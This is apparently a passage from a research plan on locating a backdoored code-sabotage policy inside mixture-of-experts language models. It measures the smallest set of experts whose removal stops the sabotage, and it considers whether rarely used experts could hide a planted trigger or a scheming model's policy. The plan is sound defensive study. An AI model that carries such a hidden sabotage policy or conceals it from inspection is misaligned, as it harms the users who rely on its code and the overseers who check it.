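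Let $b(S)$ be the sabotage rate on trigger requests after removing a set of experts $S$, and $b_0$ the rate in a twin that learned only the honest work. The main result is the size of the smallest set that removes 90% of the behaviour:

$$m = \min |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad b(S) - b_0 \le 0.1\,\big(b(\varnothing) - b_0\big)$$

Nobody could check every set, so any practical search gives an upper limit on $m$. The researchers should choose $S$ using one group of prompts and measure the effect of removing it on another group, counting only answers in which the code works. They should repeat the measurement with barring, zeroing and replacement, and compare each result with 99 placebo sets of the same size that run on the same tokens.

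| Grade | Smallest set | Placebo sets | What the experts do otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive isolation | A few experts | Most of the sabotage remains | Almost never run without the trigger, even on very varied text |
| Partial localisation | A few experts | Most of the sabotage remains | Run regularly and contribute to ordinary work |
| Distributed behaviour | A large share of the experts, or no set works | Often stop the sabotage about as well | Most of the model's ordinary work |

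If transplanting the experts into the clean twin made it commit the sabotage too, that would strengthen either of the first two results. If removing experts never stops the sabotage, whichever set is removed, but restoring the original attention weights does, the policy depends on attention.

Comparing the sparse models with the dense models would show whether experts make a difference. The dense models have no experts to remove, so the researchers would look in both kinds of model for the smallest set of feed-forward neurons whose removal disables the policy. If the sets are equally small, training concentrates this kind of policy whether or not the model has a router.

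How the result varies across conditions matters as much as the average. If isolation appeared only without load balancing, developers could guard against it by keeping balancing on during fine-tuning. If it appeared when the trigger was the file name but not when it was the inferred situation, a rarely used expert could hide a planted trigger, but there would be much less reason to expect it to hide a scheming model's policy.
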